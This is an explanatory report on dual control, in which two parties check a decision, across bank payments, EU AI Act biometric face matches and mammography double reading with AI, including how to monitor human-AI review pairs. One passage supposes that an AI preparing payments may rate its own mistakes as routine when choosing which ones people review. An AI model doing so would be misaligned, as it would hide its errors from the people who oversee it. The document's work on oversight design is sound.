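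Loan officers may change what they submit to a second reviewer. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when a second person had to approve them. The approvers expected this and lowered some ratings, but more experienced loan officers raised the parts that approvers were least able to verify. Overall, the second review did not make the ratings more informative.

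Small-business ratings rely more on a loan officer's personal knowledge of the client, which may explain why Berg's risk managers did better. If so, a second reviewer is most useful when she has documents to check and a reason to disagree.

### Does a second person reduce misconduct?

A dishonest employee who needs an accomplice should find it harder to steal. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a similar idea about bribery with 192 participants. One player could offer a bribe, and one or two officials decided whether to take it and whether to do a favour in return. The favour cost the public more than the briber and officials gained. With two officials, either could block the deal, and they could exchange messages if they disagreed.

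In Schikora's experiment, corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. If two officials had each decided independently at that rate, both would have agreed to about 6% of deals. The actual rate with two officials was 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at working out which strategy paid most over ten rounds, and that this crowded out concern for the public.

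The experiment is a poor model of a bank in one respect. Both officials automatically shared in the bribe and nobody could catch them, whereas a payment checker usually gains nothing from a colleague's theft. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a rule requiring two people on the briber's side to act together. The rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Dual control is therefore most likely to deter theft if the checker has no share in the outcome and does not settle the decision privately with the maker.

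### Three ways to add AI

An AI can act as the maker, the checker or both. The table leaves out the names, times and amounts that any payment log already contains.

| Arrangement | Errors the check can catch | Errors that can pass both | What the log should also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prepares, person approves | Misread amounts and wrong payees, if the person opens the invoice | Forged invoices, wrong supplier records, anything she reads only in the AI's summary | AI version, documents it used, its original proposal, documents she opened, changes she made |
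| Person prepares, AI checks | Typing errors, duplicate payments, unusual amounts | Forged invoices, thefts designed to look normal | AI version and settings, its result, who overruled an alert and why |
| AI agents do both | Errors that vary between runs, or that separate data reveal | Misreadings by a shared base model, wrong supplier records | Each agent's model, instructions, data and login, and who can change them |

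When an AI prepares payments, the approver may read its summary instead of the source document. Suppose a German invoice is for €1.250, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, and the AI enters €1.25. An approver who reads "amount matches invoice" beside the entry may release the payment. If the screen shows her the invoice first, she has a chance to notice the error.

The log needs to show what the approver did, because a signature is weak evidence that a check took place. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of hospital practice, makes the same point about records of completed checks, because some nurses verify independently while others only confirm what a colleague tells them.

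An AI checker can compare every payment with its invoice and with years of earlier payments. Its alerts should go to someone other than the maker, because a maker who can dismiss them can still send the money alone.

Nobody can bribe the AI, but a dishonest employee could learn which payments it lets through. He might submit small irregular payments and see which ones raise an alert, much as the experienced Swiss loan officers learned which parts of a rating the approvers would leave alone. Random human checks of payments the AI has cleared would make this riskier.

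If one AI agent enters a payment and another copy of the same model approves it, both will probably read "€1.250" the same way, since language models often share errors. Ordinary software that compares the payment with the supplier's electronic invoice or the original purchase order may be a better checker than another language model, because it doesn't have to interpret anything.

Dual control also protects less against theft if the maker and checker are both agents controlled by one administrator. An employee who can rewrite both agents' instructions doesn't need an accomplice. The bank would have to give the agents separate logins and put different people in charge of them. It could also adapt the leave rule by taking an agent out of service for two weeks and having a person or another system do its work.

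### When 10,000 payments need approval

Suppose a bank's approvers normally spend 72 seconds on each payment, long enough to open the invoice and compare the details. Approving 10,000 payments takes them 200 hours. The makers get 1% of payments wrong, and the approvers catch 80% of those errors.

The bank then has an AI prepare the payments. It makes half as many errors, but it produces the 10,000 payments so quickly that the approvers have only 50 hours to check them, or 18 seconds each. They glance at the screen and catch 30% of the errors.

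| | People prepare | AI prepares | AI prepares, people review 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval time per reviewed payment | 72 seconds | 18 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Total approval time | 200 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Wrong payments before approval | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong payments caught | 80 | 15 | 32 |
| Wrong payments released | 20 | 35 | 18 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the people it replaced, yet the bank releases 75% more wrong payments. With approvers this rushed, the AI would have to make fewer than 29 errors in 10,000 payments for the bank to release fewer wrong payments than it did with human makers. The catch rates are invented, but a bank could measure its own by adding deliberate errors to the queue and stopping any that the approvers miss.

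In the last column, the bank uses simple rules to release 9,000 routine payments, such as those that match an order and go to an established supplier. People spend the 50 hours on the other 1,000, at three minutes each. If those 1,000 payments include 40 of the 50 errors and the approvers catch 80% of the 40, the bank releases 18 wrong payments, slightly fewer than before it used AI.

This works only if the rules pick the right payments. If just 20 of the errors are in the group that people review, the approvers catch 16 and the bank releases 34, hardly better than if the approvers rushed through all 10,000. The AI that prepared the payments should not choose which ones people review, because it may rate its own mistakes as routine. The bank also no longer has two people controlling each of the 9,000 payments, so the rules need the same protection from tampering as a checker's login.

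### What bank supervisors say

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's consolidated guidelines, published in January 2026, describe dual control as two or more separate entities, "usually persons", acting together to protect a sensitive function or information. The word "usually" appears to allow software to be one or both of these entities, although the passages on dual control and automation do not mention AI. A national supervisor could still require a person.

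The guidelines say that automated processes are less prone to error than manual ones but bring risks of their own, which a bank must manage through sound control of its technology. Under the guidelines, the business unit that wants any new process or system assesses its risks and controls, a separate risk department challenges that assessment, and the bank monitors the results after the change.

A bank that let an AI agent approve payments would have to take these steps. It should probably repeat them when a supplier replaces the agent's base model, since the new model may miss errors that the old one caught. The guidelines also tell banks to consider how much they depend on the same outside companies. For dual control, that means finding out whether the maker and checker agents come from one supplier or from two suppliers that rely on the same model.

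## Laws that require two natural persons

The Basel guidelines seem to let software serve as one of the two parties in dual control. Some laws are stricter and require "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as distinct from companies. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match from one of these systems until at least two people have checked it.

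### The rule on biometric matches

The law, as quoted by the compliance company Bluenote Logic, requires the match to be "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because an employee who isn't free to reject a match can't act as a check on it.

The rule covers remote biometric identification. *Recital 17*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's help desk for the Act gives the example of software that compares a face from a security camera with pictures collected from the internet. The same page excludes stadium entrances where visitors step in front of a camera and software that unlocks a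 phone. The rule also does not cover mammography, audit or payments.

Article 14(5) forbids any "action or decision" based on an unverified match, which probably includes stopping someone for questioning as well as arresting them. The company that supplies the system must either build the two-person check into the product or specify measures for the user to carry out.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the most important uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the requirement's practical effect. Because national law can trigger the exception, a suspect's protection may depend on the country.

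Recital 73 says the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It could be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its logs. Article 12 requires those logs to identify the people who verified each result.

Organisations do not have to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved the deadline for this class of system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). According to Cooley, another law firm, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

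### Two officers who see the same score

Suppose police in a country that has kept the two-person requirement search a database of a million faces for a man filmed by a security camera. The system returns one face with a confidence score of 94%. An officer compares the two images and confirms the match. A second officer, who works in another room and doesn't know the first one's answer, sees the same images and score and also confirms it. The log records both officers' names and the times of their confirmations.

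A wrong match would be hard to spot even without the score. The system has picked the closest face out of a million, so if it has picked the wrong man, he probably looks a lot like the right one. The resemblance may lead both officers to make the same mistake, and the score gives them another reason to make it.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the score could matter. An officer who sees only the images accepts 20 out of 100 wrong matches. The system gives 50 of them a high score and the rest a low one. An officer who sees the scores accepts 25 of the high-scoring matches and 5 of the low-scoring ones, or 30 in all. The table assumes that only the score links the officers' errors.

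| Who sees the score | Wrong matches the first officer accepts | Wrong matches the second officer accepts | Wrong matches both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither officer | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| First officer only | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Both officers | 30 | 30 | 13 |

Seeing the score raises each officer's errors by half, but it more than triples the number of wrong matches that both accept. If each officer accepted 30 of 100 wrong matches and their errors were independent, they would accept only nine in common. The officers do not communicate in any of these cases, so keeping them apart does not solve the problem.

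### Whether "separately" means independently

Article 14(5) does not define "separately". The more natural reading is that each officer must examine the evidence and reach a conclusion, because the rule requires both to verify the match, and an officer who clicks "confirm" without comparing the images has not verified it. On the narrowest reading, two people need only each record a confirmation, and the recital's remark about automatic logs gives this some support.

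Even on that reading, the wording requires more than the two officers' signatures, but it does not forbid showing the second officer the first one's answer or showing both officers the same score, so it does not ensure that their errors are independent.

A lawyer might argue for a stricter standard based on another part of Article 14, which names automation bias. It requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output. A screen that displays "94%" in large type above both images arguably works against this. But the medical experiments on automation bias suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

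A police force could do more than the Act clearly requires by hiding the system's score from at least one officer, or by showing that officer several similar faces without revealing which one the system had chosen. The log would also need to record what each officer saw before answering, because a reader cannot tell from two names alone whether the second check added anything.

### Who may read a mammogram

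National screening programmes differ on whether the readers must be physicians, and on whether there must be two of them.

| Programme | Human readers | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, national screening | Two physicians | May support or join them, but not replace one |
| England | Two trained readers, who may be radiographers | EDITH is testing it in place of the second reader |
| Swedish regions that use MASAI's method | One radiologist for most women, two for those with the highest scores | Its score determines the number of readers |
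| Capital Region of Denmark | One radiologist for women with low scores, two for the rest | Its score has determined the number of readers since 2021 |

German rules define independence more precisely than the AI Act does. Germany's Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) decides what statutory health insurance covers. Its cancer-screening directive, which G-BA (2026) reproduced in July with proposed changes, requires two physicians to read each mammogram independently. Neither may know the other's finding, and they must work in different places or at different times. If they disagree, they hold a consensus meeting with the physician in charge of the local programme, who is responsible for the final assessment.

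This definition stops one physician from copying the other, but the reading rule does not mention AI. Both physicians could look at the same AI marks before deciding and still comply, because an AI's mark is not the other physician's finding. The rule has the same gap as Article 14(5), though it is stricter about contact between the two people.

An AI cannot be one of the two readers because it is not a physician. Allowing one would also mean rewriting the directive's other requirements for readers. Readers must take the woman's previous screening mammograms into account, which many of the AI systems in the studies above could not do. They must read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year. They must also normally assess a set of test cases every year, a test that an AI could take too. A physician with serious failings must repeat the test, and loses permission to read if the failings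 recur.

Recent German proposals would keep the two-physician rule. G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft amendment for a vote on 15 October 2026, would lower the starting age for screening from 50 to 45. The environment ministry's draft regulation, *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, estimates that this would add about 600,000 examinations a year to the present 3.5 million. At two reads each, the added examinations would need 1.2 million physician reads, equal to the minimum annual workload of 240 readers. To relieve a staff shortage, the ministry proposes letting doctors remotely supervise some of the people who take the images, but it does not propose changing who reads them.

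Replacing a physician with an AI might require changes to several texts. BfS's *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025), a review by the federal radiation protection office, lists a regulation, the committee's directive and a national contract for doctors as governing the programme. Since May 2025, the ministry has been able to ask that office to assess a single requirement, including one on reading, without a full review of the programme. In G-BA (2025), the committee's impartial members objected to this because changes to reading directly affect the balance between benefit and harm. They would presumably object even more strongly if the ministry used this procedure to replace a physician with software.

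QuaMaDi, a regional programme in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, used to have a second, independent radiologist assess every mammogram. Since July 2025 it has allowed an AI to do the second reading, according to the health insurer AOK (2025). The programme is for women with a raised risk, a suspected cancer or past treatment. An AI may not be the second reader in routine screening of healthy women in Schleswig-Holstein.

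Some German specialists would like the national programme to move in the same direction. According to a clinical guideline quoted by the medical website DocCheck, AI could potentially take over part of double reading with at least equivalent results. Alexander Katalinic, one of the PRAIM researchers, thinks it is justifiable to drop human double reading when AI is used, according to an AuntMinnieEurope article linked to the equipment maker Hologic. He bases this on PRAIM and MASAI, though two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM.

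### The European screening recommendation

The July 2026 edition of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests double reading with AI support over double reading without it, but suggests that programmes not replace two readers with a single reader supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional, so the best choice may vary with local circumstances. The guideline's panel rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for both recommendations and as moderate for ordinary double reading over single reading.

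MASAI's mix of single and double reading falls between the two recommendations on AI. National bodies can adapt the guideline. The European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines* page lists a Swedish adaptation in progress and an Italian adaptation of the AI recommendations. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*, ten Italian scientific societies have accepted the European advice and proposed a further recommendation. The article says the change should free staff for other tasks.

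Following the European recommendation could make the two readers less independent, because automation bias can affect both if they see the AI's marks while deciding. A service could reduce this risk by showing the marks to only one reader.

### The rule that two people must direct a bank

Article 13 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive (2013/36/EU) allows a supervisor to authorise a bank only if at least two persons effectively direct its business. Bankers sometimes call this the four-eyes principle, so it is easy to confuse with the payment control of the same name, which has a different purpose.

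The rule that a bank must have two suitable directors prevents one person from running the business alone. It does not require both directors, or any two employees, to approve a particular loan or payment, so a bank with two such directors would comply even if software released every routine transfer. The directors would still be responsible for the bank's controls, and the bank would have to justify its use of software under other rules, such as those on operational risk.

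### Whether the law should require people

Accountability is a good reason to require a human reviewer. A physician who misses an obvious tumour can be asked to explain the mistake, and she may be sued or lose her permission to read mammograms. A court can hold an AI's supplier responsible for a defective product, but the supplier may be unable to explain why the system missed a particular cancer.

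People also need to be able to contest a decision. If a system wrongly identifies a man who was abroad on the day of the crime, he needs to reach someone who can consider this new fact and has the authority to reject the match.

Both arguments support having at least one responsible person, but neither shows that there should be two. A second person may even weaken accountability if each assumes the other looked carefully. The audit standards make one individual responsible for the second review.

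A third argument, that people and machines fail in different ways, supports keeping a person in the pair, but it doesn't favour two people over one person and an AI. In the Danish study, two radiologists' misses overlapped slightly more than a radiologist's and an AI's did. If the aim is to have two readers who make different errors, a law that requires two physicians may exclude the better combination.

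The case for requiring two people is stronger when one of them might abuse the decision. An officer who wanted to detain a personal enemy could confirm a false match alone, but under Article 14(5) he would need a colleague to confirm it too. The consequences of an error also matter, because a false match may soon lead to someone's detention, whereas a woman recalled in error after a mammogram has more tests before anyone treats her for cancer.

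Article 14(5) also requires more human checking than the mammography rules do. Two officers check a match the system has already made, which gives three assessments in all, whereas a mammogram gets only two when an AI replaces one of the two radiologists.

The main objection to requiring two people is the time it takes. Two officers may need only a few minutes for each match, and there may be few matches, but Germany's two-physician rule already requires about seven million reads a year, nearly all of them for healthy women. The physicians could otherwise spend some of that time on women who need further tests.

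A second person may also add very little, as the $81 trillion credit and the study of nurses showed. A legal requirement may make this worse if an organisation treats two names in a log as proof of two checks. Each person may also take less care because they know the law requires somebody else to look.

The requirement may also prevent a service from using a better arrangement. The method tested in the MASAI trial found more cancers with far fewer readings, but a German screening service could not adopt it because only one physician would read most women's mammograms. Defenders of the two-physician rule can fairly reply that one trial with one product is a narrow basis for changing a national law. This is a reason to require more evidence, but it weakens if further trials have similar results.

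For mammography, the better rule would probably set standards for how many cancers the pair finds and how many healthy women it recalls, with at least one physician responsible for the result. Screening services can measure both rates. Such a standard is much harder to apply to face matches, because police may never learn that a match was wrong. Requiring two people is more reasonable there, but the law should also control what they see. It could borrow Germany's definition of independence and add that at least one person must judge the match before seeing the system's score.

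## Monitoring a human and AI pair in service

Only measurement can show whether the second reviewer still catches what the first misses, even where the law requires two. A clinic can't rely on trial results alone for this, because its AI, X-ray machines and readers keep changing. The European Society of Breast Imaging advises that any service using AI in screening must monitor it rigorously, including recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). Those rates describe the service as a whole, so to judge the pair, the service also has to record what each reader contributed.

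### From a baseline to live use

A service can introduce the AI in five steps:

1. **Set a baseline.** Count the cancers and false alarms that both human readers flagged, that only the first flagged and that only the second flagged. This shows what the AI has to replace.
2. **Run the AI silently.** It analyses current mammograms, but nobody sees or acts on its answers.
3. **Adjust the threshold** using the silent results, then check the new setting on later cases.
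4. **Go live in stages.** The AI could first join two human readers, then replace one of them at a few clinics.
5. **Keep measuring**, with limits chosen in advance.

*High Time for Pathology AI*, which covers a related field, recommends separate warning and stop limits. Crossing a limit leads to an investigation or, if patients may be at risk, a temporary suspension. It also recommends a plan for restoring the previous version after a bad update.

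*A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes running the Mia software silently beside double reading in Birmingham for eight months and reviewing the cases where it disagreed with the readers. Specialists at one of 14 UK sites that tried an AI this way judged it "not currently of sufficient accuracy" for the national programme, according to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*.

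### The silent run at 12 London sites

In the second phase of Kelly and colleagues' NHS study, Google's AI ran silently at 12 sites belonging to two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. The analysis included 9,266 of their 10,878 cases.

The researchers had chosen each service's threshold using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the AI was flagging far more women than they wanted, so they raised the threshold.

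| Women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By the AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| By the first reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| By the AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| By the first reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Kelly and colleagues wanted the AI's flag rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and arbitrations to stay below two and a half times the number with two human readers. The one adjustment they report brought service 1 to the two-point limit but left service 2 more than five points above its first reader. They call the process iterative, and by their own rule service 2 would have needed another adjustment before going live.

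Suggested causes of the shift include newer X-ray machines, a different mix of women, and human readers who had become less likely to flag healthy women. The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts, and would score a breast with cancer higher than a healthy one about 98% of the time in both the old and the new data. A new threshold can correct for a general rise in scores, but it can't fix an AI that no longer ranks cancers above healthy tissue.

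Service 1's first two weeks of data covered 1,358 women, enough to estimate the AI's 11.3% flag rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. But probably only about ten of those women had a cancer that screening found, too few to measure how many the AI missed. The researchers therefore had to raise the threshold without knowing how many cancers the AI would stop flagging. A service in the same position could first test the new threshold on known cancers from the same machines.

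### When a machine or the AI changes

A software update to the X-ray machine can change how often the AI flags cases, even if readers notice no difference in the images. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe an earlier study in which an upgrade changed image sharpness in a way people could hardly see. They report that the AI then flagged about four times as many cases, until a new threshold brought the rate back down.

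An audit of 498 UK machines found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its control software, so a single national threshold for the AI is unlikely to suit every clinic. But setting a separate threshold for each machine takes a lot of data. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices, but these included only 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device.

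The Scottish study GEMINI paused all changes to the X-ray machines while it ran. The AI's supplier had advised adjusting the threshold beforehand, but the study team lacked the time and approvals. A permanent service can't put off upgrades forever, so its engineers need to warn the screening team before each one, and the screening team should then repeat the silent check.

Updates to the AI need the same check. *Performance across different versions* compares two versions of one product. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the update, which could help a pair by catching cancers that one of two radiologists would have missed. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which screening had missed altogether.

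### What to track

| What to count | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Women the AI flags, by machine and software version | An upgrade has shifted the scores |
| Women each human reader flags | Readers are deferring to the AI, or becoming more cautious without a human colleague |
| Cases flagged only by the AI or only by the human | One reader is copying the other, or raising more false alarms |
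| Arbitration decisions, by who raised the flag | The panel is dismissing or accepting the AI's flags out of habit |
| Cancers found, by who flagged them | One reader has stopped adding anything |
| Interval cancers, with both readers' original answers | The readers are missing the same cancers |
| Cases without an AI result | A technical fault has left women with only one reader |

Disagreements are the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose a reader and an AI disagree about 10% of women in January and 6% in December. An update may have removed some of the AI's false alarms, the reader may have learned to recognise a sign she used to overlook, or she may have stopped contradicting the AI.

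*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports feedback from 33 users in Moscow, who agreed with the AI in 79.2% of 8,406 responses. If that rate rose to 95%, nobody could tell from the rate alone whether the AI had become more accurate or the radiologists less critical.

A service where readers normally see the AI's answer can test for deference by hiding it in a random share of cases. If a reader agrees with the AI 96% of the time when she can see its answer and 90% when she can't, the answer is influencing her. The service can then check whether seeing the answer makes her more likely to miss cancers that the AI missed. Readers who never see the AI's answer can't copy it, but they may still search less carefully because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

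### How long it takes to notice missed cancers

Suppose an AI's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. A service wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula gives the number of cancers it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If screening finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 109 cancers takes about 13,600 screens, or between six and seven months for a service that screens 25,000 women a year. The service would still be measuring sensitivity only for cancers that somebody had found, so it could miss a decline in the AI's ability to detect the others.

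It takes longer to notice that the AI is catching fewer of the first reader's misses. In the Danish data, the AI caught 32% of them. Detecting a fall to 16% would take about 46 first-reader misses, or about 15,500 screens at the Danish rate. That is only slightly more screening, but many of those cancers would be found only during the following two years.

Problems that affect a small group of women take even longer to detect. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their own detection rate it would take about 20,000 to 26,000. Their group of women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers.

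### Ways to find out sooner

The AI's flags provide the earliest warning of a problem. In London, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the screening, while the first human reading took about two days. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of chest X-rays, tracks an AI's flags with a running total of departures from the expected rate. Suppose an AI should flag 6 of the 100 women screened each day but starts flagging 12. The total grows by about six a day and passes a limit of 30 in about five days. Ordinary daily variation mostly cancels out. However, the total would stay flat if the AI flagged the right number of women but the wrong ones.

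A second human can also read a random sample of the cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends that radiologists check some of the X-rays the AI has called normal, because staff report too few incidents for those reports to be enough on their own. In mammography, sampling would reveal changes in readers' habits quickly but missed cancers slowly. In England, the second reader alone flags about 8 cancers per 10,000 women screened. At that rate, if a service screened 25,000 women a year and sampled 10% of them, the extra reader would read 2,500 mammograms and find about two such cancers a year. A national programme that sampled 10% of two million screens could expect to find about 160.

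Planted cases give faster answers because the service already knows which women had cancer. The NHS tests its readers with PERFORMS, which uses difficult mammograms with known outcomes. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* compared two versions of Lunit's AI on 600 of these cases and found no significant difference in accuracy. Specificity was 87.4% for the older version and 88.2% for the newer one. A test set can also show whether the AI marks the tumour itself. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) examined this using 1,200 mammograms.

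Testing the AI and the readers separately doesn't show how they work together. To test that, the planted cases should include cancers that the AI misses, shown with the AI's wrong answer if the reader would normally see it. If readers usually find 75% of such cancers but become too trusting and find only 50%, about 21 readings would be enough to detect the change. In ordinary work, a radiologist would encounter about three such cancers a year, as estimated earlier for Google's AI, so reaching 21 would take about seven years.

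Readers may behave differently if they suspect they are being tested, and a test set with many cancers encourages them to recall more women. Mixing a few planted cases into the daily list reduces both problems, but the software must remove the planted cases before anyone contacts a patient.

Reviewing interval cancers is the slowest method, but it can reveal cancers that a second human reader would have missed too. Specialists look at the original mammogram, judge whether the tumour was visible, and check what each reader recorded. The service needs complete records for this. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing interval cancers, so they supplemented them with data from a national system.

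A sensible programme would use all four methods. The running total and planted cases can give a warning within days or weeks, while the random sample and interval cancers show whether the tests reflect ordinary work.

### Cases the AI cannot read

Some women will have no AI result because they have breast implants or extra images, or because the system failed. In GEMINI, an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the AI never received the images of 4,992 women, or 29.1% of those eligible. It could not read 10.4% of the examinations it did receive.

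The women in GEMINI still had two human readers. If the AI had replaced one of them, the software would have had to send every case without an AI result to a second person, because it should never treat a missing result as negative. A service that screens 25,000 women a year and has no AI result for 10% of them needs enough staff for 2,500 second reads, plus a reserve for days when the AI is down. The service could also delay results during a short outage, since women in England normally wait up to two weeks for them.

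GEMINI checked whether the lost images came from an unusual group of women. The human readers' recall and cancer detection rates were almost the same with and without the fault, so the fault probably affected women more or less at random. A fault that affected only one type of machine could do more harm to particular groups of women.

### Readers who read less

Replacing one of the two readers with an AI halves the routine reading done by people. If a service keeps the same staff, someone who used to read 8,000 mammograms a year would read about 4,000, below the English minimum of 5,000. The service could keep fewer readers, but would then have less cover during an outage.

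Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed, and endoscopists search live video while mammogram readers search still images. The fall is still large enough for breast screening services to test for the same effect. They could have readers take a test set without AI every year and compare the results with those from before AI was introduced.

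### Who is responsible when both miss a cancer

The AI and the radiologist may both clear a woman who develops a lump a year later. If specialists can't see the tumour on her mammogram even in hindsight, perhaps nobody was at fault. If they can, the radiologist may have to explain why she missed it. The service may also share responsibility, because it chose the AI's threshold and decided that one human reader was enough, and so may the supplier if it released a faulty update.

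*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, says that responsibility for substandard care has historically fallen on clinicians, but that liability may extend to the developer and the healthcare organisation when clinicians use AI. Whether it does depends on national law and the contract. A service should therefore decide in advance who approves updates, who monitors the flag rates and who can suspend the AI.

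Monitoring also needs records, which should include the AI's version, threshold and score, the machine's software, and whether the reader saw the AI's answer before giving hers. These records must be kept for years, because an investigation of an interval cancer may begin two or three years after the screen. FAMOS kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and its researchers were too late to analyse part of the data from one site.

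Schiaffino and colleagues advise that radiologists may overrule an AI without explaining why in the report. That is reasonable for a medical report, but recording a brief explanation in a separate log would help the service learn whether its readers have good reasons for rejecting the AI's flags.

### Monitoring audit files and payments

Audit firms and banks can count flags, disagreements, overruled alerts and missing AI results, as a screening service does. The main difficulty is finding out how many errors both reviewers missed.

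Banks can monitor the pair more easily. They find many wrong payments within days through reconciliation, and they can test the approvers with the deliberate errors suggested earlier. However, a skilled forgery may never be detected, so a low count of known errors doesn't prove that the check works.

Audit firms can plant errors in copies of old files and see whether the team's AI and the reviewer notice them. They can also ask a second team to repeat part of a randomly chosen audit without seeing the first team's conclusions. Restatements are the closest audit equivalent of interval cancers, but they are rare and may come years later.

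Two separate reviews of the same batch give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose a person finds 40 wrong payments, an AI finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The AI found half of the person's 40, so if the two work independently, it probably found about half of all the errors. Its 30 findings then imply a total of about 60. Together they found 50, so both missed about ten.

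This estimate is too low if the person and the AI tend to miss the same errors, and the lists can't show whether they do. Planted errors can help, as long as they include kinds that are difficult for both reviewers, such as a convincing forged invoice.
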